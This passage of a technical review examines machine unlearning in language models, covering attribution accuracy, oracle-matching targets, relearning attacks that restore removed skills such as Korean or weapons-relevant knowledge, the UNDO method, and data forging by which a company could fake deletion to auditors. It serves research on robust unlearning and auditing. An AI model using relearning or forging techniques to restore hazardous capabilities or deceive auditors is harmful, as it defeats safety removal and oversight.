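On TOFU, DareU came close to the retrained Llama 2 on the forget set and lost 12 points on the retain set. On the abstracts, it removed only a little over half of what retraining removed and lost about 20 points on the retain set. It still had the best combined score of the methods compared on both datasets. About 4% of its answers to the TOFU forget questions were gibberish, compared with 24% for NPO. Unlearning took 39% as long as retraining for Llama 2 on TOFU, and 20% as long on the abstracts.

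The argument for a target of zero holds only if the attribution function can always tell whether the forget set caused an answer. The classifier uses only the answer's text. If the retain set contains the same facts, the retrained model will state them, and the classifier may still attribute the answer to the forgotten owner. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding 400 paraphrases of the forget set to the retain set. The retrained model's overlap on the forget set was then 55.9 and DareU's was 45.3, so DareU forgot more than it should have. On their combined measure of closeness to the retrained model, where 1 is perfect, DareU scored 0.80 and further training on the retain set scored 0.92, although Lu and colleagues describe DareU's performance as unaffected.

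A low attribution score also does not rule out gibberish. Lu and colleagues show one question on which the retrained model's answer scores 0.006 and a string of repeated words scores 0.28, so the objective favors the fluent answer there. But the model that collapsed under gradient ascent has an average score of 0.013, the lowest they report, while DareU's average is 0.324. They give no average for the retrained model. DareU may therefore stay fluent because of the loss on the retain set and the limits on each update. Lu and colleagues suggest that the retain-set loss may explain the low rate of gibberish.

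Longer training exposes the same weakness. The result for Llama 2 on TOFU comes from a single pass over the data, which left the forget-set overlap at 40.7, just above the retrained model's 38.1. After two passes it was 32.3, and after three it was 27.4. Because the classifier's scores stay above zero, the reward keeps driving the overlap down after it has fallen below the retrained model's, so the developer again has to know when to stop training.

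## How accurate the predictions are for language models

Reducing the number of targets helps only if the predictions behind them agree with real retraining. For language models, most of the evidence comes from linear datamodeling scores. In a typical test, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on a random half of a small set of Wikipedia articles, and checks whether an attribution method correctly ranks their losses on held-out passages. In a companion test, each retraining run starts from pretrained GPT-2 and makes three passes over the data.

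Even predictions that score highly on such a test may be inadequate for unlearning, for four reasons. They may rank the changes correctly but get their sizes wrong. They may work for random subsets but fail for a forget set of related documents. They may also work for a short fine-tuning run but fail for pretraining. Finally, correctly predicting the retrained model's loss on a given text is not enough to determine what that model would write.

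### Size and order

Suppose three documents say that an invented composer was born in Lyon, and a developer wants to remove all three. The table shows how much each removal lowers the log-odds of "Lyon" in a sentence about the composer.

| Document removed | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Interview | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Concert programme | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the effects add up, every prediction is exactly three times the true effect, for single documents and for any combination of them. The predicted order is still right, so the score is 1. The original model gives "Lyon" a probability of 90%, which is a log-odds of 2.2. Retraining without the three documents lowers the log-odds by 1.7, which brings the probability down to 62%. The predicted drop is 5.1, so the unlearning target is a probability of 5%.

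An ordinary correlation would not detect this error either, because multiplying every prediction by three leaves the correlation unchanged. Retraining a few models would reveal it, because a plot of the actual changes against the predicted ones would have a slope of one third. Dividing the predicted changes by three would then correct the target, if the same factor applies to other outputs and forget sets.

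Some attribution methods deliberately discard the size of the influence scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both rescale their scores so that a few sentences with very large gradients do not dominate. The rescaled scores can rank sentences, but they do not give a number to subtract from a logit. MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual training run, is more promising because its predicted losses for fine-tuned models needed no rescaling.

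### Whole training runs and short windows

Lee and colleagues tested whether MAGIC's accuracy on fine-tuned models extends to training from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text mixed with synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic appeared as worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal explanations and computer code. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, and the 200 test problems used the reverse order. The larger model solved all 200 after a third of its training. They then used MAGIC to estimate how much each block of 512 tokens affected the loss on correct solutions.

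Over the whole run of the 86M model, MAGIC gave no finite score for almost 45% of the blocks. The derivative it carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, the derivative grows by a factor of 10³⁸, close to the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers, in about 17,500 steps, and this run had 30,518. Lee and colleagues then clipped the derivative whenever it grew too large. This made all the scores finite, but the linear datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds.

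Each of those scores rests on 12 retrained models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Clipping also changes the derivative and may have caused some of the error. The usual remedy is a larger smoothing constant in the optimiser, but at the settings Lee and colleagues tried, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 189 under ordinary training.

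Attribution worked much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the 152M model, trained each for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only those steps. To check the predictions, they repeated the 100 steps from the same checkpoint 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Problems solved at the start | Loss without removal | Typical change in loss after removal | Median score |
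|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.00027 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.00023 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.00008 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.000006 | 0.99 |

A much simpler method, which compares gradients at a single checkpoint, scored 0.21 and 0.13 on two of the 152M windows. MAGIC's predictions are very accurate in these tests, but the changes being predicted are very small. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.1% to 1.1%, whereas unlearning a memorised passage may require raising the loss on it to many times its original value.

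Predictions were less accurate over longer windows. On the 86M model, with 256 blocks per step, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, then fell to 0.28 over 200 and to −0.08 over 400. The score was also low with small batches, at 0.08 for 64 blocks per step. Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together in some of these comparisons, so they cannot tell how much of the decline each one caused.

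A hundred-step window covers about 0.1% of the 152M model's training, and it measures an example's effect at the end of those steps, not on the finished model. If a document appeared early in pretraining, a developer needs to know how much of its influence remains after all the later steps. Short windows are therefore mainly useful when the forget set appears only in a brief final stage of training, such as a fine-tune.

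### Where the errors come from

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a related group of methods into three kinds. These methods also follow training step by step, but use approximations to reduce the computation. To find the true effect of an example, the researchers left it out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and measured the difference in loss.

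One kind of error occurs when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one the developer used. Most of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table shows its rank correlation with the true effects for two language models, each at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

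| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps take the weights further from the point where the approximation is exact. It also grows with the number of training steps after the example, because each step adds a little more error. Rounding and variation between processors add a much smaller amount.

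MAGIC differentiates through the optimiser the developer used, so it avoids the mismatch with AdamW. It still relies on a first-order approximation, which may explain the drop in accuracy between 100 and 400 steps, although Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. Pretraining is hard for all these methods because errors can build up over its many steps.

Deng and colleagues also estimated the size of the error for each example without retraining. On small networks that classify handwritten digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. If this method also worked for language models, a developer could use it to leave the least reliable targets out of the fine-tuning.

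### One run or the average of many

Lee and colleagues' rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated between different seeds of the 86M model, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. Broader patterns persisted across runs. For instance, worked examples and isolated facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

This affects whether to target the average oracle or the original model's twin, the oracle with the same seed and batches. Averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds gives the average effect, but if the scores from any two runs have a correlation of 0.05, a developer would have to average about 80 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the true average. Computing the scores for one output and one seed takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs, so 80 seeds would take as much as 240 to 400 training runs for each output.

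Measuring the average effect directly also takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) tested removing 50 training sequences, one at a time, from the data for a small GPT-2. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that were each missing a different sequence, a total of 2,550 runs.

A different problem with targeting one particular run at larger scale is that the run may not be repeatable. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, retrained parts of OLMo 2, an open language model with published checkpoints and training data. Even with the same starting checkpoint and batches in the same order, repeated runs gave different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across processors. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points over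 three such runs.

The twin is a reasonable target for a short fine-tune that a developer can replay exactly, but the average is a better target for pretraining. Unlearning does not require a model to match its own twin. The low correlations between seeds suggest that much of a single block's effect resembles the effect of changing the seed. This part of the effect changes the outputs in no consistent direction, so unlearning does not have to reproduce it.

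### What retraining does to facts

Retraining experiments show that a model often knows a fact only partly because of the documents that state it. At two early points in OLMo 2's training, Nadkarni and colleagues identified facts the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced every document in the next batch of data that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained again. Accuracy on those facts fell, but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

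Replacing every document that mentioned *either* name did prevent the learning, but it meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 4.7% when replacing only those that mentioned both. In another experiment, the researchers used a keyword search to find documents relevant to multiple-choice science questions. Replacing these documents lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of questions from 90% to 48%, still well above the baseline of 25%.

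These runs covered only 150 to 500 steps, and the model had already trained on earlier documents about the same facts. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided that problem by training complete models from scratch, with and without the relevant sentences. They removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was fairly rare. Among 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

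The small net change in accuracy hides many changes on individual facts. The filtered model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but its net loss was only about 103, so it must have gained about 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that removing text about one fact can stop a model from giving a wrong answer about another. For example, with less text about Warsaw, a model may stop giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders. Whatever the cause, an average over many facts is a poor guide to the target for any one of them.

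The result was different for grammar. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words like "anymore" that usually need a negation, accuracy on such sentences fell from 86% to 54%, about the level of guessing. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will forget every kind of content to the same degree.

### Withheld skills and first-order predictions

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which no check occurs, to study what models learn about a skill without being trained on it. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move the player actually made above all other legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, almost as often as fully trained models (68% to 71%).

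In a related experiment, the researchers kept the checks in the games but did not train the model to predict the replies to them. The model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. An unlearning target would therefore be wrong if it either removed all knowledge of how to respond to check or left that knowledge intact.

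Marosi and Antal also trained models on only a fraction f of the examples of a skill, and found a simple rule for the odds of a correct answer:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Here odds(1) is for a model trained on all the examples, odds(0) is for a model trained on none of them, and all the models have the same loss on other text. For small chess models, the rule predicted the log-odds with a typical error of 0.04. For capital cities in a 7-billion-parameter language model, the error was 0.14, smaller than the difference of 0.31 between two seeds. The errors were larger for six other skills, from 0.26 to 1.7. The rule does not replace retraining, because finding odds(0) requires the oracle, a model that never trained on the skill.

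The chess experiment shows that a first-order prediction can badly underestimate the effect of removing a whole skill. Keeping 10% of the chess examples had the same effect as giving all of them a weight of 0.1, so f, the fraction kept, acts like the importance weights in an influence calculation. Late in training, odds(0) was about 1.5% of odds(1), so removing all the examples lowers the log-odds by ln(1/0.015), or 4.2. If the odds are linear in f all the way up to f = 1, the slope there predicts a fall of only 0.985. For a fully trained model that gives correct answers a probability of 99%, the first-order target would be 97%, while the oracle, retrained without the chess examples, would give them 60%.

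The error was smaller earlier in training, when odds(0) was about 13% of odds(1). At that point, the actual fall was 2.0 and the first-order prediction was 0.87. First-order predictions of this kind therefore become less accurate as the model improves.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* gives a more general reason for such errors. When the examples in a group affect the model in similar ways, each pair adds to the effect of removing the group, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size. A sum of individual influences omits these contributions. For small classifiers, adding an estimate of them improved agreement with retraining, but the paper does not repeat this test on language models.

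Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models show the same weakness. Lee and colleagues took the 152M model at the point where it solved its first test problems, then continued training with one format removed at a time. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed. Without isolated facts, it solved 126. Yet the average influence score of each format was small and changed sign between windows, so adding up the scores would not have reliably predicted the drop to zero. Some of that drop may reflect unfamiliarity with the test's format rather than worse arithmetic, because only the worked examples use that format.

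Influence scores can still identify text that affects a model's accuracy. Dai and colleagues computed them for 15 points of grammar in models with 67 million parameters. For each, they set aside the sentences that directly contained the construction and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order. In every case, across five seeds, accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. The experiment confirmed the direction of the effect for a large selected group of sentences, but did not test its predicted size.

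Small models may be a better way to predict the size of the effect. Marosi and Antal measured how reducing the training examples delayed several skills in models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and used the results to predict the delay in 7-billion-parameter models. They measured the delay by how much further a model's loss on other text had to fall before the model reached a given level of skill. The predictions were off by only 0.058 on average. This supports estimating a large model's targets from small retrained models, at least for general skills. The experiment did not test memorisation of passages, which depends more on model size, or predict the probabilities of individual tokens.

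### Loss and generated text

A model's loss on a fixed answer can change long before its generated answers do. In Lee and colleagues' short windows, MAGIC predicted changes in loss even when the model solved no test problems at the start. The number of problems the model solved changed by only a few over a whole window. The wording of the problems affected that number much more. Some models solved up to 99% of arithmetic problems written in symbols or in the verbal format, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. An accurate prediction for one wording may therefore be little help in predicting the answers to another.

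*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) comes closer to measuring generation. It starts from sentences the model wrote, finds the training examples that contributed most to them, and retrains from scratch without those examples. The retrained models had a higher loss on the sentences than models retrained without the examples that competing methods chose. This shows that the original sentences became less likely, but not what the retrained models would write instead.

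### Conditions in which predictions have matched retraining

Predictions for language models have matched retraining most closely in short fine-tunes and in pretraining windows of up to about 100 steps. In these tests, the researchers repeated the original run with the same seed and batches, but removed around 1% of the data at random, and measured the loss on held-out text. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC becomes less accurate when more data is removed, and even the TOFU forget set is 10% of the fine-tuning data.

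None of these attribution experiments compared predicted token probabilities on the forgotten text with those of a retrained language model. TOFU oracles are quick enough to train for this comparison. It would need several oracles per forget set to separate prediction errors from differences between seeds, and the results should include errors in log-probabilities as well as rank correlations.

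## What output matching leaves in the weights

Better attribution methods might eventually predict an oracle's outputs almost perfectly. Fine-tuning towards those predictions would then give a model that answers as an oracle does, but its weights would still be derived from the original model's. Someone who can train the model further might notice a difference from an oracle that querying alone would not reveal.

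### Relearning after a near-perfect match

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this with true oracle outputs, so prediction errors could not affect the results. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The Korean text was the forget set, and the oracle was a model of the same design trained only on the English. A second experiment used 300-million-parameter models and aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

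In both experiments, oracle matching made the original model's outputs almost identical to the oracle's. The researchers also trained a randomly initialized model on the oracle's next-token probabilities.

They then tested *relearning*, which means recovering a removed skill by training further on data like the forget set. They trained each model for 500 steps. In the language experiment, this was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the original model had trained on. They tried ten learning rates and used the most successful one at each point, as a determined attacker would.

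The fine-tuned original model regained the forgotten skill much faster than the oracle did, in both experiments and at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the oracle. Both students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights.

Longer fine-tuning is unlikely to solve the problem. In the language experiment, oracle matching trained on all two billion tokens once, as much text as the original training. DMM fine-tunes for less than 5% of the original training, so the weights have less training in which to change. No one appears to have published a relearning test of DMM, but even perfect predictions would only make it equal to oracle matching, which failed here.

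### Why the same outputs can hide different weights

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let v be the strength of an internal feature that computes a skill, and let u be the weight that connects this feature to the output, which is u·v. The original model has u = 1 and v = 3, so it outputs 3. The oracle outputs 0.

Fine-tuning the original model towards 0 changes both weights, but gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant. Here that quantity is −8, so training ends at u = 0 and v = √8, or about 2.83. The output matches the oracle's exactly, but training has only disconnected the feature from the output, leaving it with 94% of its strength.

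Suppose the oracle began training at u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. By the same rule, it ends at u = 0 and v = 0.17. If both models now train towards an output of 3, the fine-tuned model's output initially rises about 270 times as fast as the oracle's, because the speed is proportional to u² + v². It reaches 90% of the target in about a fifth of the time.

Large networks allow far more such differences. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a short proof for classifiers. The last layer multiplies a list of features by a matrix W to produce the logits. If z is a nonzero list of numbers for which Wz = 0, adding z to the features of every forgotten image changes the features but none of the logits. A ResNet-18 has 512 features before the last layer and only ten logits on CIFAR-10, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting the output.

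This proof does not directly explain the result with Korean. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than features before its last layer, so if the last layer is fixed, the logits normally determine those features. But the earlier layers can still differ, because many different computations can produce the same final features.

In ridge regression, matching the retrained model's outputs recovers its weights, but the results of methods without targets still depend on the starting weights. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers two models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so their weights differ slightly. Gradient ascent on the same forget set makes their predictions on other inputs diverge exponentially, and after enough steps at least one of them must be far from the retrained model. Fixed targets prevent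 this divergence in the outputs, but in a deep network they do not remove the models' internal differences.

### Forgotten classes in the internal features

Yong and colleagues looked for such differences in image classifiers. They applied seven unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 to make it forget the airplane class of CIFAR-10, and compared the results with ten networks retrained without airplanes. Several methods reduced accuracy on airplanes to zero, as retraining did.

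The researchers then froze each network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer on all ten classes. This *linear probe* measures how easily a simple classifier can pick out airplanes from the remaining features. They also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the same images relate to one another in two networks' features and equals 1 when the relations are identical. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the networks on five airplane images and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new airplane images.

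The table includes SCRUB and three methods not discussed so far. Amnesiac unlearning, in its original form, subtracts the weight updates recorded for the forgotten data. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D changes the internal features directly.

| Model | Probe accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained models, airplanes | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 0.58 | Not applicable |
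| Retrained | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 0.63 | 15–16 |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0.09 | Never reached |

The retrained networks' 45% is the right baseline for the probe, because features learned from birds, ships and trucks also help to distinguish airplanes. SSD, POUR-D and Amnesiac score well above it, so their features still contain information about airplanes that the retrained networks' features lack.

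Which method forgets best depends on which of the three measures is used. SCRUB matches retraining on the probe but has a lower CKA than the original model, and it relearned airplanes fastest. By the time it had relearned them, however, its accuracy on the other nine classes was zero, so it had probably begun to label every image an airplane. Amnesiac's features contain a lot of information about airplanes, but it never relearned them within the time allowed. SSD is the clearest case of hidden knowledge because it relearned sooner than the retrained networks and was still about 80% accurate on the other classes, compared with their 36% to 58%. Three of the ten retrained networks never reached the threshold.

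These results are weaker evidence about oracle matching than the Korean experiment is. Yong and colleagues tested neither oracle matching nor DMM, and they removed a whole class rather than selected images. Zero accuracy is also a much weaker condition than matching an oracle's logits. On a membership inference test, the retrained network scored 26%, SCRUB 40% and Amnesiac 4%, so their outputs clearly differed. Poor output matching may explain some of the differences in their features.

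*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that features affect relearning. The more a model's features differed from the retrained model's, the more its accuracy differed after partial relearning. The researchers also edited the features of a model unlearned with SalUn, a method that updates only selected weights. Restoring features that the retrained model had and SalUn had lost made the model better at new tasks. Removing features that the retrained model lacked made it relearn more like the retrained model. Unlearning can therefore leave too much in the weights and also destroy features that retraining would have kept.

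Fine-tuned models also differ in how easily they relearn. *SHRED* (2026) trains a language model towards fixed targets, made by lowering some of the model's own logits. After a relearning attack, its score for knowledge of the forget set rose by 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a retrained model, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. This suggests that fixed targets may leave less hidden knowledge than methods that push outputs or activations away. But NPO and RMU scored near zero before the attack, so their scores had more room to rise, and SHRED's targets are not an oracle's outputs.

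### Damaging the weights before matching

If the starting weights preserve the skill, one remedy is to start again from random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tried this without an oracle. The researchers suppressed the skill with an existing unlearning method, then trained a new model from random weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new model relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed one, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. This works because the new model learns only from outputs that no longer demonstrate the skill.

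Training from random weights takes about as long as retraining. The researchers therefore proposed a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which has three steps.

1. Suppress the skill with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights. If θ stands for the teacher's weights and N for random weights of the kind used to start training, the damaged weights are (1 − α)θ + αβN.
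3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the teacher's outputs, until it has regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to be kept or has completed one pass over the pretraining data.

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the copy starts from scratch. In the two-weight model, α = 0.6 without noise reduces v from 2.83 to 1.13, and relearning starts at about a sixth of its former speed. Repairing the copy does not rebuild the feature, because the teacher's output is 0.

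In the experiments, a larger α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. For Korean, the trade-off was roughly linear and even α = 0.2 helped, but for arithmetic the benefit became clear only from about α = 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than α. At the strongest settings, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did and used 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining.

That saving may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured compute in training steps. The teacher also processes the text in each step of the repair, which adds roughly a third to the compute of an ordinary step. Including this would raise the range to about 80% to 107%, unless the developer had stored the teacher's outputs.

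UNDO has a clearer advantage in labelling. To retrain without a skill, a developer has to find every example of it in the pretraining data, while UNDO's suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of that data. This advantage disappears for a deletion request, which already identifies the examples to remove. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, so suppressing a skill beforehand would add little extra work.

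A developer could use a DMM model as the teacher, although the paper does not test this. If the repair took 70% of a full retraining and DMM's fine-tuning another 5%, each request would save only a quarter of a retraining. Recovering the 500 trainings used for the datamodels would then take 2,000 requests instead of 526.

The choice of teacher also determines whether the result resembles an oracle. In the main UNDO experiments, the researchers suppressed Korean by pushing the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, almost exactly the loss from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. An oracle trained on English would instead favour English words. So UNDO can make a skill hard to relearn without matching the outputs of a model that never had it.

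The method was less successful on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, which the researchers tested with a benchmark of knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. Relearning slowed in every configuration, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 4.9 percentage points on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between slower relearning and lost general knowledge. With α = 0.25, the repair brought the MMLU score back to 49%, compared with 55% originally. With α = 0.6, the score stayed at 25%, the same as guessing. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. In the smaller language experiment, α = 0.6 had required about 35% of the pretraining data.

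### Deleting data and removing a skill

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on why the developer is unlearning. When a company runs a model on its own servers and has to remove one customer's records, outsiders see only the outputs. If those have the same distribution as an oracle's, no test of them can reveal more about the records than a test of an oracle would. Matching an oracle's outputs is also a suitable standard for claims about attribution, such as what a model would have written without a certain author's books. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests may be enough when attackers can only query a model.

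Relearning also poses a different threat for individual records than for a language. Anyone can restore a model's Korean by training it on new Korean text, but an attacker who trains on a private record must already have it. The danger is that training on related data could restore a record the attacker lacks, which the Korean experiment does not test.

The case for output matching is weaker when a developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. It fails if the aim is to keep a dangerous skill from people with this access, because they can use whatever remains of the skill in the weights. A suitable test for this purpose measures how well the model performs the skill after a strong attempt to restore it.

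The aim also affects which retrained model is the right reference. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. Untraining aims to match a model retrained without the forget set, while unlearning in their sense aims to match one retrained without *any* example of the behaviour or concept, including those the developer never found.

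Suppose a training set contains 1,000 documents about making a certain toxin, and a developer finds 50 of them. A model retrained without those 50 would still be able to explain how to make the toxin, and so would an unlearned model that matched it perfectly. Membership inference could not detect this failure, since it tests only whether the 50 documents affected the model. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted data in which unlearning methods worked when the forget set contained every corrupted example but failed badly when it contained only some.

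Hidden knowledge can remain even with a better choice of reference. In the Korean experiment, the forget set was all the Korean text, so the oracle is the same under both definitions. The fine-tuned model matched that oracle's outputs and still relearned Korean quickly. To remove a dangerous skill, a developer therefore needs both a reference that lacks the skill altogether and weights from which the skill is hard to recover.

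Some skills may have no suitable reference. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, because these can arise from many kinds of training data and no particular subset is responsible for them.

### Why a matching model does not prove deletion

A regulator or customer may want proof that a company has deleted their data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the finished model cannot provide that proof, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

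Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For example, gradients of 1 and 3 average to 2, and so do gradients of 0 and 4. A dishonest company could therefore replace every batch in its training log that contained the deleted record with a batch that lacks it but produces nearly the same update. The log would then show a training run that never used the record but ended at exactly the weights the company already had. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. It would let the company claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model.

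Forging gets easier with larger batches because the averages vary less. Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network trained on handwritten digits. For steps that had used a chosen image, they drew random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. They forged only individual steps, not a complete log. The steps were also small, which makes an error of 10⁻⁶ less impressive.

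Later work questions whether forging would deceive a careful auditor. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks do not reproduce the gradients closely enough to escape detection. Exact substitutes can exist in theory, but they are hard to find among valid images. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to be a good substitute. It still describes forging as a serious threat, since a company could construct its substitutes deliberately.

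Even if forging never works in practice, no one can tell from a model's weights how the company obtained them. For instance, if the model never memorised an example, removing that example from the training data would change almost nothing, so the original model already resembles an oracle. Thudi and colleagues regard it as a contradiction that a company could satisfy the definition by doing nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues instead consider doing nothing the correct way to untrain such an example.

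The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning avoids part of the objection by comparing procedures instead of single models. It fixes the training procedure, including batch sampling, and random sampling would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce a run of specially chosen batches. Predictive data attribution also assumes a fixed recipe, so the result of retraining is well defined even when another dataset could lead to the same weights. But an outsider still has to trust that the company followed the procedure.

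A low KLoM score also does not show that a company applied the tested method to the model it sells, or that it deleted the original model and the datamodel networks trained on the forgotten examples. Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors must check the unlearning process, and suggest *verifiable computation*, which lets an outsider confirm that a program ran as described. This alone would not be enough, because a company could carry out the steps in a forged training log and prove that it had done so. The auditor would also need evidence of where the data came from and how the company chose each batch.
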